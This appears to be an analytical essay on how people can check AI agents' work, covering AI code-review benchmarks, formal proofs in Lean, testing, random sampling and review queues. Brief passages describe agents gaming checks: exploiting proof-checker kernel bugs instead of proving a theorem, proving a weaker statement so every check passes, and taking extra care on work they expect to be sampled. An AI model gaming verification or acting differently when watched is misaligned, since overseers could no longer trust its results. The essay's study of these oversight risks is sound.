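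It also gives no false-alarm rate. Every change contains a bug, so there are no clean changes on which to count false alarms, and the researchers didn't check whether findings other than the known bug were correct. Opus 5 made about six findings per review, and usually only one could match the known bug. The other five might be real problems, trivial complaints or mistakes. A model that reports more findings has more chances to match the bug, but this advantage is limited because agents ranked 89% of the bugs they found among their first three findings.

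Like people, the agents did worse on larger changes. After the researchers controlled for the kind of bug and other features of the change, each increase of one standard deviation in the number of changed lines (on a logarithmic scale) lowered the odds of finding the bug by 41%. That would reduce a 72% chance of finding a bug to about 60%. Changes that mixed source code with tests, configuration and other kinds of file were also harder to review. The median change had 189 lines, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well agents would review several days of another agent's work.

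When the agents missed a bug, they had usually opened the file that contained it. They opened that file in 95.6% of runs and reported something about it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They spent most of their steps reading and searching, and only 8% running code. Some agents believed what the code's author had written about it. In one task from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model accepted a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both explained what it was supposed to do.

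Performance fell by up to 25.5% on the private codebases. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the diff itself, compared with 46% in the open-source projects, but this difference explained only a fifth of the drop in performance.

### Time spent on AI comments

AI reviewers' comments take time to read, so they save time only if they are useful. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* covers 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects, from 2022 to November 2025. Developers adopted 56.5% of the code suggestions that people made, but only 16.6% of those from AI reviewers. AI made many more suggestions, so the number adopted was about the same, at roughly 14,600 from AI and 14,500 from people (each adoption rate multiplied by the number of suggestions). For each suggestion they adopted, developers had about six to consider from AI and fewer than two from people.

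The researchers also examined 383 AI suggestions that developers had answered but not adopted. Of these, 28.7% were wrong and 16.4% were unnecessary or already dealt with. In another 24%, the developer fixed the problem differently, so the AI comment may have been useful even though its code wasn't. AI reviewers were therefore right about a problem more often than the low adoption rate suggests. They may have improved the code less than that rate suggests, though, because their adopted suggestions added more lines and complexity than those from human reviewers.

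Nearly all of these comments were about code people had written. Only 928 conversations began with an AI reviewing an agent's code, and in 94% of those the agent was reviewing its own work. About 31% of the 928 led directly to a related code change, compared with 25% when AI reviewed people's code. These rates give little reason to think AI comments are less useful on agents' code, but the sample is small and provides almost no evidence about one agent reviewing another.

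To measure false alarms, researchers need code they know to be correct. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, used short Python functions with hidden tests. An AI model wrote the functions, all of which passed the visible tests, and an AI reviewer from a different company read each one up to eight times. A single reading caught 10.7% of the defective functions. Counting every function the reviewer objected to in at least one of the eight readings raised that to 30%, but also flagged 16% of the correct functions.

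Suppose a team gets 100 such changes, ten of them defective. At these rates, the reviewer flags about 17 changes, three of which are defective. If a person needs ten minutes to check each flag, the team spends nearly an hour per defect found. If the coding agent improves until only one change in 100 is defective, the reviewer still raises about 16 flags, and the team spends nine hours per defect found. The number of false alarms hardly falls as agents improve, because false alarms come from correct code.

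These rates don't apply to every AI reviewer. The defects in Dong's study had already got past some tests, so they were harder to catch than average, and the reviewer's instructions made a large difference. On scientific code, describing the task as one step of a calculation instead of the whole problem reduced the share of correct code flagged from 69% to 36%, but it also reduced the share of defective code caught from 88% to 73%. So a catch rate is hard to interpret without the matching false-alarm rate.

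People may also feel obliged to check whatever an AI shows them. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial at Meta in late 2024 in which an AI wrote fixes in response to reviewers' comments.

Reviews took longer when reviewers could see these fixes, because they felt responsible for checking code that only the author needed. The slowdown disappeared when Meta hid the fixes from reviewers unless they clicked to see them. This kind of extra work may partly explain why Newman and colleagues found that people who used AI for review had no less difficulty handling the volume. In their survey, 34% of respondents had set aside more time for review because of the volume.

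Companies that sell related products report better results. Jellyfish turned on Cursor's Bugbot reviewer for 18 of its engineers in June 2025. Over the next two months, they opened an average of 23.9 pull requests, up from 11.4 in the two months before, and bugs per developer fell from 2.7 to 2.2. The comparison had no control group, so anything else that changed that summer could have contributed.

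Jellyfish attributes the increase to smaller pull requests, which it says shrank from 1,481 lines to 268. But the same two figures appear in its comparison of Bugbot users with non-users in early 2026, so they may not describe a change in the same people's work. In that comparison, users opened about twice as many pull requests. At the average sizes, that is roughly 10,000 lines per user and 27,000 per non-user, so users produced less code in more pieces. Their pull requests took a median of 17.8 hours to complete, against 5.5 for non-users. The trial doesn't show that Bugbot saved reviewers any time, though small changes may well be easier to review.

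### When the human and the AI miss the same bugs

Suppose a human reviewer misses 40% of defects and an AI reviewer misses 30%. If their misses are independent, together they miss 12% (0.4 × 0.3). If the human also misses every defect the AI misses, together they miss 30%, the same as the AI alone.

CRBugBench can be used to estimate where real reviewers fall between these two cases. Opus 5 missed 20.4% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 35.8% of the bugs they had missed, a ratio of about 1.75. The table applies this ratio to the example.

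| How the misses overlap | Missed by both | Found only by the human | Found only by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12% | 18% | 28% |
| Same ratio as in CRBugBench | 16% | 14% | 24% |
| Human misses everything the AI misses | 30% | 0% | 10% |

On this estimate, the overlap lowers the combined share of bugs found by about four percentage points compared with independent misses, but each reviewer still finds many bugs that the other misses. Yang and colleagues report that people and Opus 5 together found 82.1% of the benchmark's bugs. Their decision to take half of the bugs from each source affects that total, because it sets the human share at 50%, but it doesn't affect the ratio of 1.75. The ratio could still be too high or too low, since bugs that surface after a merge may differ in other ways from those that reviewers catch.

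The calculation also assumes that the human reads as carefully as before. If the reviewer relaxes because an AI has already checked the work, and misses 80% of defects instead of 40%, the pair misses 24% even if their misses are independent. That is lower than the 40% a careful human misses alone, but twice the rate in the first row.

Misses could overlap more when the same model writes and reviews the code, because whatever caused a mistake may also keep the model from noticing it. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 248,641 pull requests by agents that had also received an AI review. In 84% of them, the same product wrote and reviewed the code, although a product may use different models for the two jobs.

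*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured how often two AI reviewers miss the same errors, using 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Claude, reviewing in a new session, found 56 of the errors, and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both models missed the same 65. That number would have been about 54 if their misses were independent and 86 if they overlapped completely. Two Claude sessions together missed 86, so replacing one of them with GPT-5.4 caught 21 more errors. But two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The study is small, and a program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors partly by keywords, which could have produced some wrong matches.

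A different reviewer can also do harm. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming problems, then review and rewrite the solutions without running them.

| Writer | Wrong at first | Reviewer | Wrong solutions fixed | Correct solutions broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | Claude | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | 10 | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 |
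| GPT-5.5 | 33 | GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 33 | Claude | 26 | 5 |

GPT-5.5 fixed most of its own mistakes, so a model can notice errors it has just made. On Claude's solutions, the outside reviewer fixed no more wrong answers than Claude did and broke many more correct ones. Ten wrong solutions are too few to compare the reviewers precisely, but the result suggests that a team should consider a reviewer's ability before considering who made the reviewer.

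The results from CRBugBench are similar. Combining three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol raised the share of bugs found from 57% to 61%, while combining reviews by three different models reached 60%. One reason may be that strong models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer, though its evidence came mostly from multiple-choice questions.

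Reviewers can't catch some bugs without the right information. In the small experiments in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found all five textbook bugs in every run. But when a function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known values, all five AI reviews flagged a sorting assumption and passed the function as correct. In the online shop, an AI reviewer can see that two files apply the discount differently, but it can't tell which is right unless someone has written down the shop's rule. More AI reviewers wouldn't help, but a colleague from the finance team might answer in a minute.

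### Choosing what people should read

In the LeadDev survey, 68% of respondents said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny. Meta's Spotlight is meant to help with this. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes how one AI pass proposes parts of a change that deserve attention and a second rejects those that are mistaken or trivial. The reviewer gets a short list, ordered by severity, with a reason for each item. On about 300 real changes, Spotlight did 2.4 times as well as Meta's existing AI reviewer at judging whether a change needed any comment.

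The researchers scored Spotlight against comments from human reviewers, excluding any that required information from outside the diff. The test therefore shows that Spotlight can send people to places where they already find problems, but not whether people who follow the list miss more in the lines it leaves out, which is the main risk of guidance. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which AI-written reviews drew expert reviewers' attention to more minor issues, but didn't help them find more serious ones or save time.

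A company can also choose which whole changes people review. Adams and colleagues give an example of how Meta's risk model might do this, flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that would cause an incident. If ten out of 1,000 changes were dangerous, people would read 100 and have a chance to stop six incidents. The other four dangerous changes would be among the 900 that nobody reads. Reviewing 100 changes picked at random would be much less effective, since it would cover only one of the ten on average. But the company has to be able to tolerate the four incidents that the model misses.

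### Approving without a person

An AI reviewer that approves changes alone has to decide whether each one is good enough, which is harder than listing possible problems. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested ten models on this decision. Each model judged 2,180 finished pieces of code written by agents, including some of its own, and half of the pieces were wrong. On average, the models were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seven models, including Claude Opus 5, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The other three were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code, so a team using one of them would still have to review about half of its good changes.

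This result is hard to compare with the 72% that Opus 5 achieved on CRBugBench because the two tests are scored differently. CRBugBench doesn't penalize a model for raising five possible problems in every change, while a model that rejected every change in Cuadron and Gupta's test would be right only half the time. The wrong code in their test also came from agents that had considered the work finished, usually after running their own tests, so the agents had probably already fixed the easier mistakes. An AI approver would have to judge agents' finished work in practice, so the 53% is the more relevant figure for this use.

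Yang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about "lights-off" software development, in which AI writes and reviews the code with little or no human supervision. They think the evidence supports it only for narrow changes with minor consequences. For anything more important, they want an accountable person to make the final decision and AI to serve as an additional reviewer.

Meta's RADAR follows roughly this rule. Its AI reviewer must give a confidence score of at least 8 out of 10 that a change is safe, and the change must also pass the other checks. RADAR has reached more than 25,000 changes a day. CodeRabbit's chief executive told Kerner that most of the company's own low-risk changes ship without human review. The company tracks the defects each engineer introduces, and anyone who ships risky changes without asking for a review needs human review until their record improves.

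That safeguard works only if a company knows which defects reached its customers. In the LeadDev survey, 22% of respondents said their organisations tracked this, fewer than the 30% that tracked how many tokens their AI tools used.

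## What can be checked without reading everything?

A team that can't read all of an agent's work can still check some things about it with formal proof, automated tests, or a random sample. Formal proof gives the strongest guarantee, followed by tests and then sampling, but a team can sample almost anything an agent produces.

### A proof of 17 million lines

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need about 42 years of full-time work to read it once. By the next day, other people had confirmed that it was correct without having to read it.

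The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers, 2m and 2n, is even. They have to supply a whole number k for which 2m + 2n = 2k, and they supply m + n. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, confirms from the rules of arithmetic that 2m + 2n equals 2(m + n). It would have rejected m − n. A long proof consists of many such steps, and the kernel can check each one without reference to the overall strategy. Unlike an AI reviewer, it doesn't judge whether an argument looks right.

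Once Lean has checked a proof, people have to examine only the statement of the theorem, the definitions it uses and the assumptions behind the proof. For example, the Riemann hypothesis is that every point where the zeta function equals zero, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has a real part of 1/2. Stating this in Lean takes about two lines. The definitions come from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and experts in Lean and number theory have vetted them.

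The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the other checks. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. They ran on an exported copy, so malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere with them.

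The assumptions need a separate check, because Lean lets an author add new ones, including the theorem being proved. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists the proof's assumptions and finds only Lean's three standard ones. One independent checker took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another took a little over three minutes on 64.

The kernel can also have bugs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) calls AI agents very effective at finding them, and Lean's developers published two reports on kernel bugs in August. An agent might therefore exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* not having seen any agent try this without being asked to. Breitner supervised Claude as it built a new checker, con-leche, and a formal proof that the checker can't accept a false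 theorem. That guarantee assumes that standard set theory is consistent and that the software used to build con-leche works properly. Lean's developers also offer a version in another programming language, since the same fault is unlikely to affect both.

On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, released a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, having removed more than 99% of the text. In ordinary software, a change that large would require a new and very careful review. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the theorem statements were identical to the originals and that all six of Lean's checkers accepted the new proof after a five-hour run. Because the statements were unchanged, nobody had to reread them.

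None of this explains why the hypothesis is true. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge released no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein has begun a guide with AI's help, but its 265-page second draft still took the central inequality from the Lean code. The draft reduced that inequality to thirteen simpler claims without proving them. Mathematicians can safely use the theorem in the meantime, but a software team that doesn't understand its own code is in a worse position because it will have to change that code.

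### Long, partial and missing statements

A formal proof lets software check a mathematical argument, but only the parts the proof covers. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three came with Lean code. Lean's kernel would have rejected a step with the wrong sign, which a human reader can miss.

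About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the code doesn't always prove the main result. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) counts 290 theorems with code, and for around 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. In one case the main result is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the code proves Corollary 5.4 of the same paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw only that the code compiled could easily assume it did.

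Even a short statement can be wrong. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts these lines as a statement but would reject any attempt to prove them. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because an agent could prove it and every check would pass.

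Some statements are also long. In October or November, the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of a branch of algebra. The definitions needed to understand the statement take up around 5,600 lines, mostly outside Mathlib, and an AI wrote them. At 200 lines an hour, reading them would take 28 hours. Xena's author hadn't met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups, and considered the proof's existence the best evidence that they were right. This is reasonable, because a wrongly defined group would probably leave a gap in the list and make the theorem false. The argument is weaker for a definition that is too broad, which would make the theorem easier to prove.

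Most of the work people give to agents has no complete statement of what would make it correct. The main obstacle to proving things about software used to be the labor involved. Langley (2026) recalls in *We have proof automation now* that engineers on seL4, an operating-system core with a formal proof of correctness, spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on designing and writing the code. AI can now do much of this work. Langley points out that once the statement is correct, in theory only the existence of a proof matters, although very complicated proofs can exhaust a computer's memory.

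Even if proofs become easier to produce, people still have to decide what to prove. The online shop could ask an agent to prove that a discount never makes an order's total negative. The proof would cover every possible order, but it wouldn't settle whether the discount should come before or after tax. To specify the whole checkout, someone would have to write down every rule about tax, refunds, expired codes and rounding, and reviewers would have to read those rules, which could be almost as long as the code. Some requirements can't be formally defined, such as that customers find an error message clear. A proof about the finished code also doesn't cover emails the agent sent while writing it.

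A mixture of proof and testing is more realistic for ordinary software. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a blogging website built entirely in Lean. The programmer concluded that it could be made correct by construction only "partly". Lean proves a few of the site's properties every time the code builds. For the rest, the site has to pass two standard test suites.

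### What passing tests can hide

A test runs the program on a particular example and compares the result with the right answer. Suppose the shop tests a $100 purchase with a 10% discount code and 5% tax. The total is $94.50 whether the program applies the discount before or after tax, so both of the conflicting files pass. With a code for $10 off, the file that applies the discount before tax would charge $94.50, and the other would charge $95.00. A thousand tests with percentage codes could miss this difference, but one test with a fixed-amount code would reveal it in less than a second and would keep checking every later change without anyone's attention.

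Tests therefore save the most reading when the people who write them have thought of the likely mistakes. METR measured how much tests can miss, using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects that scores an AI model's solution by running tests. METR paid four active maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests, 265 of which had passed the tests. The maintainers could accept each request or ask for changes. They knew that it had passed an automated grader, but not whether a person or an AI had written it.

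Reviewers disagree even about good code, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written solutions that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR treated that figure as the highest score a model could achieve and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. A model with 34% of its solutions accepted would therefore have an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, maintainers' acceptance rates still averaged about 24 percentage points below the models' test scores. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. Some of these were just untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke other parts of the code or didn't solve the problem. The average human solution in the sample changed only about 17 lines. An agent's 4,000-line change involves far more decisions that no test covers, so passing tests would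 probably be even weaker evidence that it should be merged.

The result doesn't measure what agents could achieve with feedback, because each model had one attempt, while a human contributor can normally respond to a reviewer's comments. The models were also fairly old by late 2026. The newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the last improvement METR saw between Anthropic's models was mainly in code quality, so the gap may since have narrowed. METR estimated that the gap was widening, with test scores rising 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance. That estimate was shaky, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only the best model at each date.

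Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI has found that tests from real pull requests can be too strict, because programmers wrote them to check one specific change and not every valid solution. In METR's sample, maintainers looked at failed solutions to 27 problems and found that the tests had rejected a valid solution to only one. But people had already screened that benchmark for unfair tests, which an ordinary project may not have done.

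A team can find out how well its tests catch mistakes by breaking the code on purpose. For example, someone can delete the line that adds tax, run the tests, and see whether any fail. If none do, an agent could make the same mistake and the tests would miss it. A program can make hundreds of these changes overnight and list the ones no test caught, so a person can read a short list of gaps instead of the whole test suite.

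Another option is to test a general rule on random examples. A program could create 3,000 random orders and check that both files charge the same total for each. This can reveal a conflict even if the shop has never decided which total is correct. But the orders must include fixed-amount discount codes. If they include only percentage codes, the test will miss the conflict however many orders it checks.

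### Reading a random sample

Suppose the shop's agent rewrites 10,000 product pages, and a serious defect is a missing or incorrect safety warning. There is no formal definition of a good product page, and there are few useful tests for one. A person can judge a page in ten minutes, so judging all of them would take nearly 1,700 hours. The shop reads 300 randomly chosen pages and finds no serious defects.

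To see what this establishes, let p be the share of pages with a serious defect and n the number of pages in the sample. Each page has a probability of 1 − p of being good, so the probability that the whole sample is good is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%. With any larger share of bad pages, a clean sample would be less likely than that. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

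n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

| Pages read, no serious defects | Reading time | 95% upper bound | Bad pages this allows in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 hours | 10% | 1,000 |
| 300 | 50 hours | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 500 hours | 0.1% | 10 |

The exact bounds are slightly lower. After reading for 50 hours and finding no bad pages, the shop still can't rule out that about 100 of its pages have a wrong or missing warning. One bad page in the sample would have raised the bound to about 4.7/n, or 1.6%.

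The bound on the defect rate hardly depends on the total number of pages. This is the main appeal of sampling for agents' work, since 300 pages are enough to put the bound at 1% whether the agent wrote 10,000 pages or a million. But 1% of a million pages is up to 10,000 bad pages. If a team keeps its sample the same size while its agents produce more, it will be just as sure about the defect rate, but the number of defects the bound allows will grow.

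Sampling works best against mistakes that an agent repeats. If the agent gets the warning wrong on every battery page, and battery pages make up 5% of the total, a sample of 60 pages has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Reading the sample takes ten hours, and the shop can then correct all 500 battery pages at once.

Random sampling is very bad at catching a single dangerous page. If exactly one of 10,000 pages is dangerous, a random sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, the shop would have to read 9,500 pages, which is nearly all of them. If ten pages are dangerous, the sample of 300 has about a 26% chance of including at least one, and even then it would usually miss the other nine.

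The calculation also assumes that the reader recognises every bad page in the sample. If the reader catches only a fraction d of them, the bound becomes roughly 3/(n × d). Reviewers in Baum and colleagues' experiment found 35% of the defects in larger changes. At that rate, a clean sample of 300 gives a bound of 2.9%, or nearly 290 bad pages instead of 100. Someone who has read 200 good pages in a row may do even worse. The shop could estimate d by slipping a few pages with known errors into the sample and counting how many the reader reports.

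Sampling is also harder for code because some defects involve two files that look fine separately. If a reviewer reads a random 3% of the files in a codebase, the chance of seeing both conflicting discount files is 3% of 3%, or about one in 1,100. A reviewer who follows each sampled file to the code it works with is more likely to find the conflict, but that takes more time per file. Product pages hardly affect each other, so they suit sampling much better than the checkout does.

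The shop should choose which pages to read only after the agent has finished. Otherwise the agent, or the employee in charge of it, could take more care with those pages.

### Choosing by risk

A reader with 50 hours can start with the pages where an error would do the most harm. If 50 of the 10,000 pages describe products for babies, reading all of them takes a little over eight hours. The shop is then much more likely to catch any serious error on those pages, including a single one that a random sample would almost certainly have missed. Code reviewers can likewise read every change that affects payments or passwords.

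A computer model can also rank the work. Suppose 100 of the product pages are bad, and a model matches the one in Meta's example, flagging 10% of the pages and catching 60% of the bad ones. The shop would read 1,000 pages and could correct up to 60 of the bad ones.

The ranking fails when the danger is somewhere nobody expected it. For example, a rule that selects changes to the payment code would miss a harmless-looking change elsewhere that writes customers' card numbers to an error log. A model that learns from past mistakes has a similar weakness, because a newer agent may make different mistakes.

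Reading only the flagged pages also hides the model's failures. The shop would record many defects in the flagged group and almost none elsewhere, and might conclude that the model was working well. Retraining the model on these records would make it even less likely to flag the kinds of defects it already misses. The 3/n rule doesn't apply to the skipped pages either, because none of them were in the sample.

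Adding a random sample of the unflagged pages solves much of this problem. In the example, 40 bad pages remain among the 9,000 that the model didn't flag. If the shop reads 300 of those 9,000 at random, it has about a 74% chance of finding at least one bad page, which would show that the model misses some. If it finds none, the upper bound on bad pages in that group is 1%, or about 90 pages. Reading both the flagged pages and the sample takes about 217 hours, an eighth of the time needed to read everything. The sample is the team's only direct evidence about pages that would otherwise go unread, but a busy team will be tempted to skip it because the extra 50 hours would probably correct only one or two bad pages.

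## Can human review keep pace with agents' output?

If people review everything their agents produce, output can grow only until reviewing fills all their working time, however fast the agents are. After that, people have to spend less time on each review, turn work away or leave some of it unread. Programmers disagree about which to do, and about whether a person should review every change.

### The limit set by review time

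If reviewing an agent's work takes a fraction r of the time a person would need to do the task by hand, full review limits output per human hour to 1/r times what it was before. For example, if r is 25%, a person can review four tasks in ten hours when each would take ten hours by hand. If the agent finished each task in a minute instead of an hour, the person would wait less but could still review only four in that time.

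For the office tasks in GDPval, review took 27% as long as the work, so a reviewer could check at most about 3.7 hours of work per hour. Longer tasks don't raise this limit by themselves. A 40-hour task that takes ten hours to review has the same ratio as a one-hour task that takes 15 minutes to review.

The formula leaves out the time people spend writing instructions and fixing mistakes. If these take fractions s and f of the usual time, the limit falls to 1/(s + r + f). In METR's sample of 15 pull requests, the estimated time for fixes was a little over half the time the maintainers had needed for the whole task. That would limit the gain to a factor of 1.9 even if instructions and review took no time.

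The formula also slightly understates the benefit of agents, because it compares their reviewed work with unreviewed human work. In a team that already reviews everything, a task done by hand takes H hours plus rH hours of review. The limit is then (1 + r)/r, or 1/r + 1, which is five instead of four when r is 25%.

By Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a job can't save more time than that part used to take. Most developers have work they don't give to agents. If a developer used to spend half the week writing code and the other half on meetings, planning and customer support, and reviewing agents' code takes 25% as long as writing it did, the same work now takes 62.5% as long as before. Output per hour therefore rises 1.6-fold rather than fourfold.

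Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, cites earlier research in which developers ideally wanted to spend about 7% of their time on code review, or 2.8 hours of a 40-hour week. With r at 25%, that is enough time to review about 11 hours' worth of work, much less than one person could do by hand in the same week.

### How a queue builds up

The 1/r limit is a long-run average. A team can stay below it and still have a long queue, because requests arrive unevenly and some take much longer to review than others.

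A standard model of queues shows how this happens. One reviewer can finish an average of ten reviews a day and takes requests in the order they arrive. Requests arrive at random, and the time each review takes also varies at random. If C is the reviewer's daily capacity and A is the average number of arrivals per day, the average time from a request's arrival to the end of its review is

1/(C − A) days

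| Requests per day | Average time in the system | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 days | 99 |
| 10 or more | No limit | No limit |

Going from 8 to 9.5 requests a day is only a 19% increase, but it quadruples the average time because the reviewer has little spare time to catch up after a busy day. At exactly ten, the reviewer has no spare time to make up for hours when no requests arrive, so the backlog keeps growing over the months. At 12 a day, it grows by about 500 requests in a working year.

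A little extra capacity also helps a lot near the limit. With 9.5 requests a day, raising capacity from ten reviews a day to eleven cuts the average time from two days to two-thirds of a day.

Requests that come back for another review use up capacity too. Suppose eight new requests arrive each day, and each review has a 13% chance of ending in a correction that needs another full review. The reviewer then has to do 9.2 reviews a day, and the average request spends 1.4 days in the system instead of half a day, not counting the time its author takes to correct it. If the chance is 25%, the reviewer has to do 10.7 reviews a day. That is more than the reviewer can handle, so the queue grows without limit even though new requests still arrive at eight a day. The 13% and 25% are roughly the shares of pull requests with requested changes that Pipeline Mag reported for Chen and Stratton's firms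 before and after they adopted agents. A second look at a corrected change usually takes less time than the first, so delays in a real queue would be shorter.

Few real queues grow forever, because authors give up, reviewers hurry, or a manager finds more reviewers. But a long wait can also create work. The open-source programmer Ronacher points out in *The Final Bottleneck* that many pull requests eventually become too out of date to merge, and by then the author may have lost interest. If the author does update the request, somebody has to review it again. OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, had more than 2,500 open pull requests when Ronacher wrote.

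### From lines of code to releases

If human work limits output, agents should increase the amount of code much more than the amount of finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tested this with data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers from 2022 to 2026, combining public activity with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tools. They distinguish three kinds of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that work on a task alone.

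Many people now use AI privately, so a developer with no recorded AI use makes a poor comparison. The researchers instead matched each new user with a developer who had been similarly active in the same calendar week one year earlier, and compared what the two did next. Before the new users adopted AI, their activity followed the same trend as their matches'. The researchers also ran the analysis on coding tools without AI as a check. As in the study by He and colleagues, people might still have started using AI just as they began to work harder.

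The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three kinds of tool.

| Measure | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

News reports often give different figures from the same study. Quartz (2026), for example, reported 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases, which are the estimates for agents that work alongside the developer alone. Both sets of figures are in the study's May 27, 2026 version, and MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* still used the combined figures for all three kinds of tool in September, so the difference doesn't come from a revision.

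Review can't explain most of this pattern, even though a human bottleneck would produce it. The increase has already shrunk from 17.3-fold to 2.8-fold by the time developers commit their code, which they do before asking for a review. Agents may write more code for the same feature, or developers may throw away much of what agents write. If all the code went into pull requests, the average request would be about seven times as long, far more than the growth at any company whose records researchers have examined.

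Review could help explain the drop from 2.5 times as many pull requests to 1.3 times as many releases, but so could testing or decisions about what to ship. Releases are also a crude measure of output, because a team that releases monthly will have 12 releases a year whether each contains 20 pull requests or 50.

Osmani gives a similar contrast, about four times the code for a tenth more delivered value, and attributes the gap to review work, which seems too strong. Jellyfish, writing about an early version of Chen and Stratton's study, suggests other reasons for the gap. Developers may put the time they save into testing or tidying old code, and many companies use AI mainly on low-risk work such as old bugs. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly discusses data on 28 million runs from CircleCI, whose software builds and tests code. Activity grew on the branches where developers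 try things out, while throughput on the main branch was flat or fell. According to the article, the causes were product decisions, compliance and release processes as well as reviews.

Faster review also wouldn't guarantee that anyone used the extra software. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores since mid-2025, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the first three months after release. The new apps may be worse, or people may not have discovered them yet. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, and it measures quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads.

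### How much the slow stage matters

Demirer and colleagues also estimated how far extra AI output can make up for limited human effort later in the process. They put the elasticity of substitution, which economists use to measure this, at 0.25. That is close to a strict bottleneck, an elasticity of zero, where extra code adds nothing unless human effort grows with it. If the elasticity were one, extra code would always add something, however much there already was.

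With that elasticity, and with equal weights for code and human effort, output is

Y = (½C⁻³ + ½E⁻³)^(−1/3)

where C is the amount of code and E is what people get done in the later stages, both relative to their levels before AI. The equal weights are invented to keep the example simple.

| Code | Later human work | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.26 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
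| 10 | 2 | 2.51 |

Doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%, and further code adds at most another five percentage points. Once the team has ten times as much code, doubling the amount of work people complete after the code is written doubles output. This is a good reason to invest in review, but that later work also includes testing and release decisions, so doubling the speed of review alone would achieve less.

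The result depends heavily on the elasticity. METR (2026) used an elasticity of one in a July note to calculate how research output would change at Anthropic, which was merging eight times as much code per day. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI doesn't help with the other half, output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or 2.8. The formula above gives a factor of 1.26 for the same increase in code. Output has no upper limit under METR's formula, so a hundred times as much code would raise it tenfold even if people worked no faster on anything else.

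I would expect neither elasticity to stay fixed as agents take over more of the later work.

Whether reviewers can keep up also depends on the quality of the agents' code. If agents double the number of changes and each change needs 50% more review, the total review work triples. If each change needs half as much review as before, the total stays the same.

### Limiting what comes in

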